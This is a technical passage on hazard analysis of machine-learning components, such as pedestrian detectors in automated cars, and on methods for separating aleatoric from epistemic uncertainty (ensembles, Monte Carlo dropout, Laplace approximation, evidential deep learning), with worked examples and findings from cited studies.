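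Errors also vary in how hazardous they are. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They consider this unlikely to be hazardous, since the false truck would disappear as the car drove on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could make the car slow down and cause a rear-end collision. At a crossing, a detector missed several partly hidden pedestrians but found the one most exposed to traffic. Molloy and McDermid call the resulting behaviour arguably safe.

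The effect column should also state how many frames the error lasts. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, where a sequence of wrong frames can make the road seem clear and cause the car to start turning. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, the invented car travels about seven metres during five missed frames.

The same failure also needs separate rows for different places, such as failing to detect a person in a fenced yard at walking pace and failing to detect one on a city street. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies four guidewords (loss of function, more, less, intermittent) to the functions of an automated vehicle depot and derives eight hazards. It rates their risk by speed, below 10 mph or from 10 to 25 mph, and by whether pedestrians can enter the area freely.

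A correct output can also be hazardous. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a lane-keeping system on a road where traces of removed lane markings are still visible. The learned component locates an old line correctly and estimates the distance to it accurately. The car then follows the wrong line and may drift into the neighbouring lane. A low uncertainty score would be justified because the component measured the line well, but it would give no warning of the hazard.

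Smith and colleagues call this the "expected and accurate" mode, one of four *hazard contribution modes*. An output is expected if it resembles what the engineers saw during validation, and unexpected otherwise. Either kind can be accurate or contain an error, and it counts as a hazard contribution mode only if it can put the whole system into a hazardous state. They expect to handle much of the expected behaviour through prevention, using better training data and testing, and rely more on monitoring during operation and backup systems for unexpected behaviour.

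Smith and colleagues' example of an unexpected error is a missed pedestrian in dark clothing against an equally dark background. They attribute the miss to a rare situation that the training data did not represent, which is an epistemic cause. But if the clothing matches the background pixel for pixel, the cause is aleatoric and more such images will not help. The four modes do not distinguish these explanations, so an analyst who uses them still needs the uncertainty column. Smith and colleagues describe the modes as a guide to systematic thinking and do not consider them complete.

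### HILLS: guidewords at three levels

Qi and colleagues tried a method they call HILLS on the underwater vehicle. They applied guidewords separately at each level to look for causes further back, in how engineers build a learned component.

At the system level, HILLS works much like ordinary HAZOP. For the data flow from the camera to the classifier, the deviation "no action" puts the vehicle on an erratic path, because the current pushes it while it does nothing. One cause is a brief loss of sensor data. The suggested safeguards include an acoustic guidance system and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain. That rule depends on a trustworthy uncertainty score, but the published tables do not cover how such a score could fail.

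The *lifecycle level* covers data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings and deployment. Here "less" and "more" refer to amounts of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues call problems at this level latent hazards, because a bad label causes no harm until a vehicle acts on it. They also record deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data, as threats.

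At the *inner level*, the analyst divides the network itself into elements. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is an element, while in a larger one the analyst groups layers into blocks. A deviation such as "wrong extracting" can mean that a pooling layer, which condenses the image, has discarded detail the network needed.

One of the new guidewords is "incapable", for data that nobody can label. An uncertainty column would have helped here, because the table for the labelling step gives "wrong label" and "incapable label" the same latent hazard, low prediction accuracy, and the same two remedies: a reliability requirement for critical objects and a check of the labels. An annotator can correct a wrong label once a check finds it, but checking doesn't help when nobody can label an image, because the image may not contain the answer.

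Qi and colleagues also tried to connect the levels. If the same guideword appears at two levels, as "no" does in "no action" and "no localisation", the analyst asks whether one deviation causes the other. They concede that this works only when experts happen to choose identical guidewords, and that the choice is quite subjective. They also sketched a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes and effects by conditional probabilities, but its numbers are only illustrative. The study produced new guidewords, causes and safeguards for one vehicle. It did not compare HILLS with ordinary HAZOP on the same system, so it doesn't show how many more hazards the extra levels reveal or how many more hours they take.

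### How far anyone has tested such worksheets

The effect column is the easiest to test, because engineers can inject a deviation and observe the result. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) did this in *SCALOFT* with a simulated drone that surveys a mine. For "late", they delayed the detection of a human by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down. For "unintended", they simulated a false collision alarm every 20 seconds, and after one of these the drone hit a wall. For "more", they enlarged the threshold for reaching a goal, and the drone collided before its next waypoint. All three faults violated a safety requirement. Three hand-picked faults are a small sample, but the second result suggests that false alarms can be dangerous.

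Putting numbers in the worksheet's rows is harder. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine HAZOP with fault trees, which trace a hazard back to combinations of causes and their probabilities. They aim to turn a safety target for the whole vehicle into a limit on how often the learned component may misclassify a random input. They regard this as the most practical approach for now, but say there is no definitive answer to how such a limit should be derived.

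A full worksheet also cannot show that the team has found every hazard. Guiochet points out that no single technique does. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, says that the missing specifications and opaque decisions of learned components make hazard analysis very difficult. It advises teams to analyse the whole system before the component. For the invented car, this means starting with the two vehicle-level hazards, the missed pedestrian and ghost braking, and working back to the detector.

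The uncertainty entries have the least supporting evidence. Molloy and McDermid, Qi and colleagues, and Proma and colleagues apply guidewords to what a system does or to how engineers build it, but not to the uncertainty it reports. The last two rows of the worksheet above are a plausible extension of HAZOP that still needs a trial. It is also unknown whether two teams would assign the same kind of uncertainty to the same missed pedestrian.

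*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts guidewords to test how well decision-makers understand an AI system. In one of its exercises, someone plants two or three substantive errors in a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without knowing how many there are. A manufacturer could run an inexpensive trial by planting errors in the uncertainty column in the same way. For example, it could label a missed pedestrian "aleatoric" even though a detector with the same camera and a larger training set had found the pedestrian, then count how many analysts object.

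## Estimating the two kinds with Bayesian methods and ensembles

To fill in the uncertainty column for a frame, the analyst needs a number for each kind of uncertainty, which a single trained network does not supply. If the detector gives a 50% probability of a pedestrian, either kind could be the cause. Bayesian methods and ensembles both keep several models that fit the training data, run each on the same image and compare the outputs. The models' average uncertainty counts as aleatoric, and their disagreement counts as epistemic.

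The reasoning behind these methods comes from Bayesian statistics. Engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before training. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training images. The ideal prediction averages over the whole posterior, but nobody can compute that average exactly for a network with millions of weights. Practical methods differ mainly in how they find a few sets of weights to approximate the posterior.

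### Splitting the entropy

Suppose there are $M$ models, and model $m$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_{m,c}$. Their average is $\bar p_c$. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log \bar p_c.$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_{m,c} \log \frac{p_{m,c}}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

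The right-hand side is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of model, which is how much knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the answer. The inner sum is zero for a model that matches the average and positive for any other, so the epistemic part cannot be negative. The table applies the formula to two models, with all values in nats.

| Probability of a pedestrian from each model | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
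|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 48% and 52% | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.001 |
| 1% and 5% | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.007 |

A controller that receives only the average gets 50% in each of the first three rows. *JUCAL* compares the first case to several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who contradict one another.

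The last two rows both have a gap of four percentage points, but the epistemic value is about nine times higher when the probabilities are near zero. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) gives the general rule. With two classes and a large training set, mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. Mutual information is inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

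The aleatoric figure of 0.056 in the second row may be too low. *JUCAL* points out that common networks tend to give near-certain outputs on inputs far from their training data, so confident but contradictory predictions from two models are not evidence that the image determines the answer. The analyst should record high epistemic uncertainty and leave the aleatoric entry open. Models that are too simple for the task cause a different error, because their shared inability to fit the data raises their average entropy and so looks like aleatoric uncertainty.

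### Splitting the variance

For a distance, each network outputs an estimate $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Kendall and Gal describe how to train both with one loss, where $y$ is the true distance:

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2.$$

The training data don't need labels for the variance, because minimising the loss pushes the variance towards the typical squared error. For example, if the estimate is typically 2 metres off for a certain kind of image, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 100 gives 2.32. In practice the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which avoids division by zero.

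A network can lower this loss by inflating the variance instead of improving the estimate. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) credits Seitzer and colleagues with identifying this problem and addresses it by training the estimates first and introducing the loss afterwards.

Given several such networks, the law of total variance separates the two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

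Suppose three networks put a pedestrian at 38, 40 and 42 metres, each with a variance of 4 square metres. The aleatoric part is 4 square metres and the epistemic part is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 square metres. The total is 6.67 square metres, a standard deviation of about 2.6 metres. Some software divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$ and would report an epistemic part of 4 square metres, so the worksheet should state which formula was used.

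In 2017 Kendall and Gal tested whether the two kinds of uncertainty respond to data as they should. They trained a depth network on a quarter, half and all of a 400-image dataset. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the fully trained network on indoor images from a different dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance fell slightly.

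### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Engineers train one network with dropout, then run it many times on each image, removing different units each time. They treat each pass as a separate model and put the outputs into the formulas above. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining.

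Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training approximately fits a particular family of distributions to the posterior. In this family, whole columns of the weight matrices switch randomly between zero and a learned value. The real posterior may look quite different. The disagreement among predictions from different dropout samples also depends on the dropout rate. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) objected that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. If engineers fix the rate without using the data, the method looks more like an ensemble whose members share weights.

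The repeated passes can be slow. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image on the hardware of the time, and 50 passes often made such networks 50 times slower. At that rate, each image would take 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 104 metres. Running passes in parallel shortens the delay if there is enough memory, and a network with dropout only in its last few layers has to repeat only those layers.

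More recent results are mixed. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, compared several methods on large pre-trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 76.6% on photographs of flowers. For a language model answering multiple-choice questions, it barely changed accuracy and reduced the calibration error only from 13.4% to 12.4%. The results also depend on the network. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to two classifiers of clothing images and found the more accurate one markedly overconfident, so a manufacturer that changes its network has to check the estimates again.

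### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks with the same design. In the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, engineers start five networks from different random weights, train each on the whole training set in a different random order, and average their predictions. Each network trains with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the Gaussian loss above. The ensemble needs about five times as much training, memory and computation as one network, although its members can run in parallel.

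Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each member on its own random sample of the training images, drawn with replacement. Each sample contained only about 63% of the distinct images, and the results got worse. They therefore trained every member on the full set, so the members differ only in the random choices made during training. The method relies on these choices leading to different answers wherever the data do not determine the answer.

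Jain and Bates tested what this disagreement measures. They gave the training examples random weights to imitate collecting a new dataset, repeated this many times, and trained several networks with different random seeds on each version. This let them split the epistemic estimate into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the data. The last two columns give slopes of fitted lines relative to the seed part.

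| Task | Training examples | Data part | Ordinary deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

An ordinary ensemble thus captures most of the seed part and leaves out the data part. For the skin lesions, the data part is about 40% of the total (0.66/1.66). Leaving it out matters less for the photographs, where seeds account for most of the estimate.

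Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. That advice is doubtful for the dinosaur costume, because reweighting existing images cannot show what a network would learn from a costume that none of them contains. The theory also assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities, which is hard to defend for a real detector.

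### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from one normally trained network and measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. If the loss barely changes in some direction, the data do not determine the weights in that direction, and many values remain plausible. The method approximates the posterior with a normal distribution,

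$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, \mathcal{H}^{-1}),$$

where $\theta^*$ are the trained weights and $\mathcal{H}$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that point. A network with ten million weights would have a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries. Engineers therefore often use the last-layer version, which *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) defines as a normal distribution over the last layer's weights with all earlier weights fixed. If the last layer has 1,000 weights, its Hessian has a million entries.

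Engineers can add the Laplace approximation after training, even to a network they have downloaded. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies it this way to models that link images and text. The last-layer version needs only one pass through the network and a short calculation at inference. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) found that it added negligible computing time, whereas deep ensembles and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long as a single network.

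The method needs little computation but makes strong assumptions. The normal distribution covers only one group of similar solutions, while separately trained networks can find quite different ones. The last-layer version also assumes that the earlier layers are correct. If those layers turn a person in a costume into the same internal features as an empty road, the two images will produce the same output whatever the last layer's weights are.

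In tests by Daxberger and colleagues, the last-layer version lowered the average confidence of a small-photograph classifier on out-of-distribution images from 76% to 69%. But the AUROC for detecting those images rose only from 0.921 to 0.922, while a deep ensemble reached 0.940. A newer comparison by Turkoglu and colleagues had similar results. On the multiple-choice questions, the last-layer version cut the calibration error from 13.4% to 11.6%, and a version covering all the fine-tuned weights cut it to 5.4%. A method of this kind that samples from the posterior took 313 milliseconds per input on a smaller language model, compared with 3.1 milliseconds for an ordinary pass.

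### Cheaper ensembles from one pre-trained network

Teams now often start from a large pre-trained network, and keeping several complete copies of it may be impractical. Turkoglu and colleagues let the ensemble members share most of their weights. Their *singular value ensemble* factorises each weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ contain directions in the network's internal features, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ set how strongly each direction counts. Every member uses the same directions but has its own singular values, biases and final classification layer. The members start with random changes of about 1%, and joint training increases the differences between them.

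For an eight-member ensemble built on a language model, this increased the number of parameters by 1.0%, compared with 700% for eight separate networks. It saved little time because every member still needs its own pass. The eight members took 21.9 milliseconds together, compared with 24.8 milliseconds for eight separate networks run one after another.

With four members, the method was about as accurate as a deep ensemble on a set of small photographs (85.6% against 85.4%) and had a lower calibration error (2.1% against 3.9%). The result depended on good pre-training, and the method came last when the shared network started from random weights. Turkoglu and colleagues also warn that members can inherit biases from the shared network. They tested the method on classification tasks, but not on a pedestrian detector.

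The experiments also show that the epistemic estimate depends on the size of the random changes made to the ensemble members at the start. With no changes, the members stay identical and the mutual information is zero. Changes of 1% gave a mutual information of 0.039. Changes of 10% raised it to 0.106, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 76.3%. In another test, the average mutual information on familiar images was 0.007 for the singular value ensemble and 0.110 for a deep ensemble. For both, it rose more than threefold on unfamiliar images. If the hypothetical car brakes gently above a certain epistemic score, its engineers must reset that threshold whenever they change the estimator.

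### Calibrating both parts together

Temperature scaling does not solve this problem. Applied to an ensemble's average prediction, it raises or lowers the total uncertainty everywhere, although the ensemble may overestimate one kind and underestimate the other. *JUCAL* proposes two constants instead. If $f_m$ is the raw output of member $m$ before the softmax and $\bar f$ is the average over members, the corrected output is

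$$f_m' = \frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}.$$

The constant $c_1$ mainly adjusts the aleatoric part, and $c_2$ scales the disagreement. Engineers try combinations of the two on labelled examples held out from training and choose the pair that gives the correct labels the highest log probability.

Suppose two ensemble members in a two-class problem output log-odds of 1 and 3 for a pedestrian, or probabilities of 73% and 95%. Their average prediction is 84%. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the log-odds become 0 and 4, and the average falls to 74%. If both members had output 2, the prediction would have stayed at 88%, because the correction lowers confidence only where the members disagree.

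In tests on text classification, the method reduced the average penalty for poor probabilities (the negative log-likelihood) by up to 15%. It also reduced by up to 20% the number of classes a system had to list to include the right one with high confidence. On most of the datasets, five members corrected this way outperformed fifty members with ordinary temperature scaling. The correction took a few minutes on ordinary processors and required no retraining. These gains apply to data that resemble the calibration examples. Where all members give the same output, the disagreement remains zero whatever the value of $c_2$.

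### Choosing an estimator for the car

Suppose one pass of the detector takes 15 milliseconds, the camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds, and the car's computer runs passes one at a time.

| Method | Passes per frame | Time | Distance at 50 km/h | What the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 15 ms | 0.2 m | The trained network and its training images |
| Deep ensemble, five members | 5 | 75 ms | 1.0 m | Five full training runs |
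| Singular value ensemble, eight members | 8 | 120 ms | 1.7 m | A good pre-trained network and one joint training run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50 | 750 ms | 10.4 m | A network trained with dropout |

The last two methods do not finish before the next frame arrives, so they would need parallel hardware or fewer passes. A manufacturer that buys its detector from a supplier may be unable to retrain it, and could then use only the Laplace approximation, or dropout if the supplier used it. For a manufacturer that can train its own network and run the extra passes, a small deep ensemble with joint calibration seems the better starting point, because last-layer Laplace performed poorly on unfamiliar images.

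In the multiple-choice test, increasing the singular value ensemble from one member to four cut its calibration error from 12.1% to 5.8%, and sixteen members cut it to 3.8%. Turkoglu and colleagues recommend four members for ordinary tasks and eight or sixteen where uncertainty matters more.

Rare disagreement is a stronger reason for a larger ensemble. Suppose one in ten networks trained on the manufacturer's images would recognise the person in the dinosaur costume. If one of five members gives a 99% probability that a person is present and the others give 1%, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.45 nats, which is easy to notice. But the probability that all five members miss the person is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. It falls to 0.19 with sixteen members and 0.005 with fifty.

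This calculation treats the ensemble members as independent, but *JUCAL* notes that they are independent only given their shared training data. If no network trained on those images would recognise the costume, every member might output 1%. The total uncertainty would then be 0.056 nats and the epistemic part zero, however many members the ensemble had. Training one member on separately collected images could make it disagree with the others, although adding those images to every member's training set would probably improve the detector itself.

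## Estimating the two kinds with evidential methods

*Evidential deep learning* trains one network to output a prediction and both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks on each frame. The single pass makes it about as fast as last-layer Laplace, but it needs its own training loss, so a manufacturer cannot add it to a finished detector without retraining.

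The network outputs the parameters of a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over possible predictions. If the detector assigns a 50% probability to a pedestrian being present, this distribution also shows whether 10% or 90% would still be plausible. Its spread serves the same purpose as the disagreement between models in an ensemble.

### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the version for classification. They replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative number $e_k$, called evidence, for each class $k$. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. With $K$ classes and total strength $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probabilities and the *vacuity*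 are

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

Evidence works like a count of earlier examples. More evidence concentrates the distribution more tightly around $\hat p$ and lowers the vacuity. Suppose the detector distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and everything else. The last two columns of the table show the entropy split used for ensembles, in nats.

| Evidence | Probabilities | Vacuity | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
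|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| (9, 0, 0) | 83%, 8%, 8% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.03 | 1.09 | 0.01 |

The first and third rows have the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier would give the same output for both. In the third row, the network has plenty of evidence that the image could be any of the three classes, which means high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. In the first row, it has no evidence. The first row's aleatoric figure of 0.83 is only an average over every possible set of probabilities, and an analyst should not read it as a fact about the image.

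Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes, where evidence of 40 for one class gives a vacuity of 10/50 = 0.2. With three classes, the same evidence gives 3/43 ≈ 0.07. A threshold chosen for one detector may therefore be wrong for another with more classes.

The training loss for one image has three terms:

$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

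Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first term is the prediction error and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far apart two distributions are, penalises evidence for the wrong classes. The engineer chooses its weight $\lambda$.

In one of the original tests, Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1. Between 60 and 100 degrees, a softmax network classified it as a 2 with high probability. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply starting at about 50 degrees.

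### Evidence for a distance

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to continuous quantities such as distance. Their network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over the possible means and variances of a normal distribution. From these they calculate

$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

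The parameter $\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean, so doubling it halves the epistemic variance. If the detector puts a pedestrian at $\gamma = 40$ metres with $\nu = 1.5$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 8$, the aleatoric variance is 4 square metres and the epistemic variance is 2.67 square metres. The three networks that put a pedestrian at 38, 40 and 42 metres gave the same two values.

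The loss combines a term for goodness of fit with a penalty, $\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$, that grows with both the prediction error and the amount of evidence the network assigns. Amini and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates were too low with $\lambda = 0$ and too high when $\lambda$ was too large. On nine small datasets, their network had competitive accuracy and took 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 milliseconds for a five-member ensemble running in parallel.

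### Why training favours certainty

A network can learn probabilities from labels because the labels of many similar images show how often each answer occurs, but they do not show how unsure the network should be about those probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising a loss on such labels therefore does not reward a faithful second-order distribution.

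Suppose the label is "pedestrian" and the network outputs $\alpha = (10, 1, 1)$. The first two terms of the classification loss above, the error and the variance, add up to 0.042 + 0.022 = 0.064. If the network outputs $(100, 10, 10)$ instead, the probabilities and the error stay the same, but the variance falls to 0.002 and the sum to 0.044. This output represents about ten times as much evidence, though the network has received no new images. With no penalty, the loss is lowest when the distribution has shrunk to a single point, even if the network has trained on only ten examples.

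The penalty prevents this collapse, but $\lambda$ determines how much uncertainty remains. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the second-order distribution that minimised the loss. This entropy ranges from 0, for complete certainty about the coin's bias, to 9.97, for complete ignorance.

| $\lambda$ | After 10 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
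| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 4.87 |

In the last two rows, uncertainty does fall as data accumulate, so the method does better in the simulation than one would expect from the argument. But an engineer who has seen ten tosses can get almost any uncertainty estimate by changing $\lambda$. The values were nearly the same for a coin that landed heads only 5% of the time.

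Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, say that the formal proofs wrongly set the entropy of a single-point distribution to 0 instead of minus infinity. The argument about the unpenalised loss does not depend on that entropy, and Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about penalised losses with a different argument.

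### One prediction, many splits

The regression loss has a different weakness, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability. Amini and colleagues average over the second-order distribution before comparing that average with the label, so any two distributions with the same average fit the data equally well. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that many such distributions exist, for both the Dirichlet and the normal-inverse-gamma case.

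For a distance, the average is a Student's t distribution centred on $\gamma$, with $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom and squared scale $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. One can change $\nu$ and $\beta$ together without changing that scale. These three outputs, all with $\gamma = 40$ and $\alpha = 3$, fit every possible label equally well:

| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric (m²) | Epistemic (m²) | Total (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
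| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 9 | 12 | 6.00 | 0.67 | 6.67 |

The data can determine the total uncertainty but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. An analyst who saw the first row would ask for more training images, while one who saw the last would ask for a better sensor. The penalty selects the first row because $2\nu+\alpha$ is smallest there, and it would do so however many images the network had been trained on.

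Jürgens and colleagues also compared evidential networks with a reference in a simulated two-class problem. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 newly drawn training sets and took the spread of the predictions as the epistemic uncertainty that a good method should give. This spread measures how much the prediction depends on the training sample, though they do not regard it as the only possible standard.

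The evidential networks differed substantially from the reference at 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, especially in the region without data. With a regression-style loss and no penalty, repeated runs on the same data produced very different second-order distributions. With a classification-style loss and no penalty, the estimated evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty made training more stable in both cases, but Jürgens and colleagues show that it works like an "uncertainty budget", because the penalty's weight $\lambda$ sets the total epistemic uncertainty across the training examples.

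### More data, same uncertainty

Shen and colleagues worked out what several common classification losses lead to when the network is fully flexible and the data are unlimited. The best possible output is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p_k}{\lambda},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. The total strength is $K + 1/\lambda$, so with three classes the vacuity is 3/13 = 0.23 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3/103 = 0.03 for $\lambda = 0.01$. It has that value on every familiar image, whether the image is clear or ambiguous. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues has no such simple solution, but it too has a fixed target that ignores the amount of data.

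The aleatoric estimate also depends on $\lambda$. For an image that certainly shows a pedestrian, the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, but applying the entropy split to the formula gives 0.47 nats with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.10 nats with $\lambda = 0.01$.

Shen and colleagues then trained evidential networks on increasingly large samples of real data. Accuracy on held-out examples rose, while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. If the car's manufacturer added a hundred thousand night images and the epistemic uncertainty score did not change, the team could not conclude that the images had failed to improve the detector. Nor would a low score before the addition have shown that the detector already had enough night images.

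### Ranking errors with an unfaithful score

Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential methods often detect out-of-distribution inputs well because detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, not getting the amount of uncertainty right. Shen and colleagues go further and describe the methods as out-of-distribution detectors. Training makes $S$ large on familiar images, in the hope that it stays small on others. In their tests on small photographs, a smaller $\lambda$ improved detection, although it pushes the reported epistemic uncertainty on familiar images towards zero.

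The losses above do not determine $S$ for a person in a dinosaur costume if the training set contains nothing similar. Some older variants train on unfamiliar inputs to keep $S$ low for such cases. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from this on real data, and the results were sensitive to the network's design.

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) tested how well the uncertainty scores separate errors from correct predictions in a recogniser of 30 spoken words. They withheld the most uncertain predictions until 99.9% of the remaining ones were correct, then calculated the correct answers as a share of all recordings.

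| Network | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Evidential, with penalty | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Evidential, without penalty | 75.6% | 47.1% |

Vacuity gives a usable ranking here if training includes the penalty, but the ordinary network with entropy did at least as well and needed no special loss. The gap narrows at a less strict target of 99.5%, where the ordinary network scored 94.5% and the penalised evidential network 93.6%. Hayta and colleagues used one dataset and only familiar kinds of input, so the comparison does not show which score would respond to an unfamiliar input such as a costume.

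Some users of evidential methods now accept the criticism but continue to use them. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, treats its evidential output as a heuristic. It relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, so the estimated uncertainty depends partly on when training stops.

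### Repairs from 2024 to 2026

Several recent fixes address other problems. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) deals with training examples for which the network outputs almost no evidence. These examples produce almost no training signal, so the network stops learning from them. Fixing this can improve training, but the loss still contains no information about how much epistemic uncertainty the network should report.

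Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, give the method a Bayesian interpretation and derive new rules for setting the penalty. They trained a network on small photographs and tested whether its vacuity separated them from pictures of house numbers. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking on which 100 is perfect, was 92.6, compared with 79.1 for the original method. However, Liu and colleagues call vacuity "distributional" uncertainty, a more accurate name, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty about the network's weights. They accept the objection that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. As they corrupted the images more severely, vacuity also followed a different trend from an ensemble's epistemic estimate.

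*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives its loss from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing ignorance. The method takes about ten lines of code and performs competitively on benchmarks. The engineer must still choose the loss's penalty weight, and a good benchmark ranking would not show that the uncertainty shrinks at the right rate.

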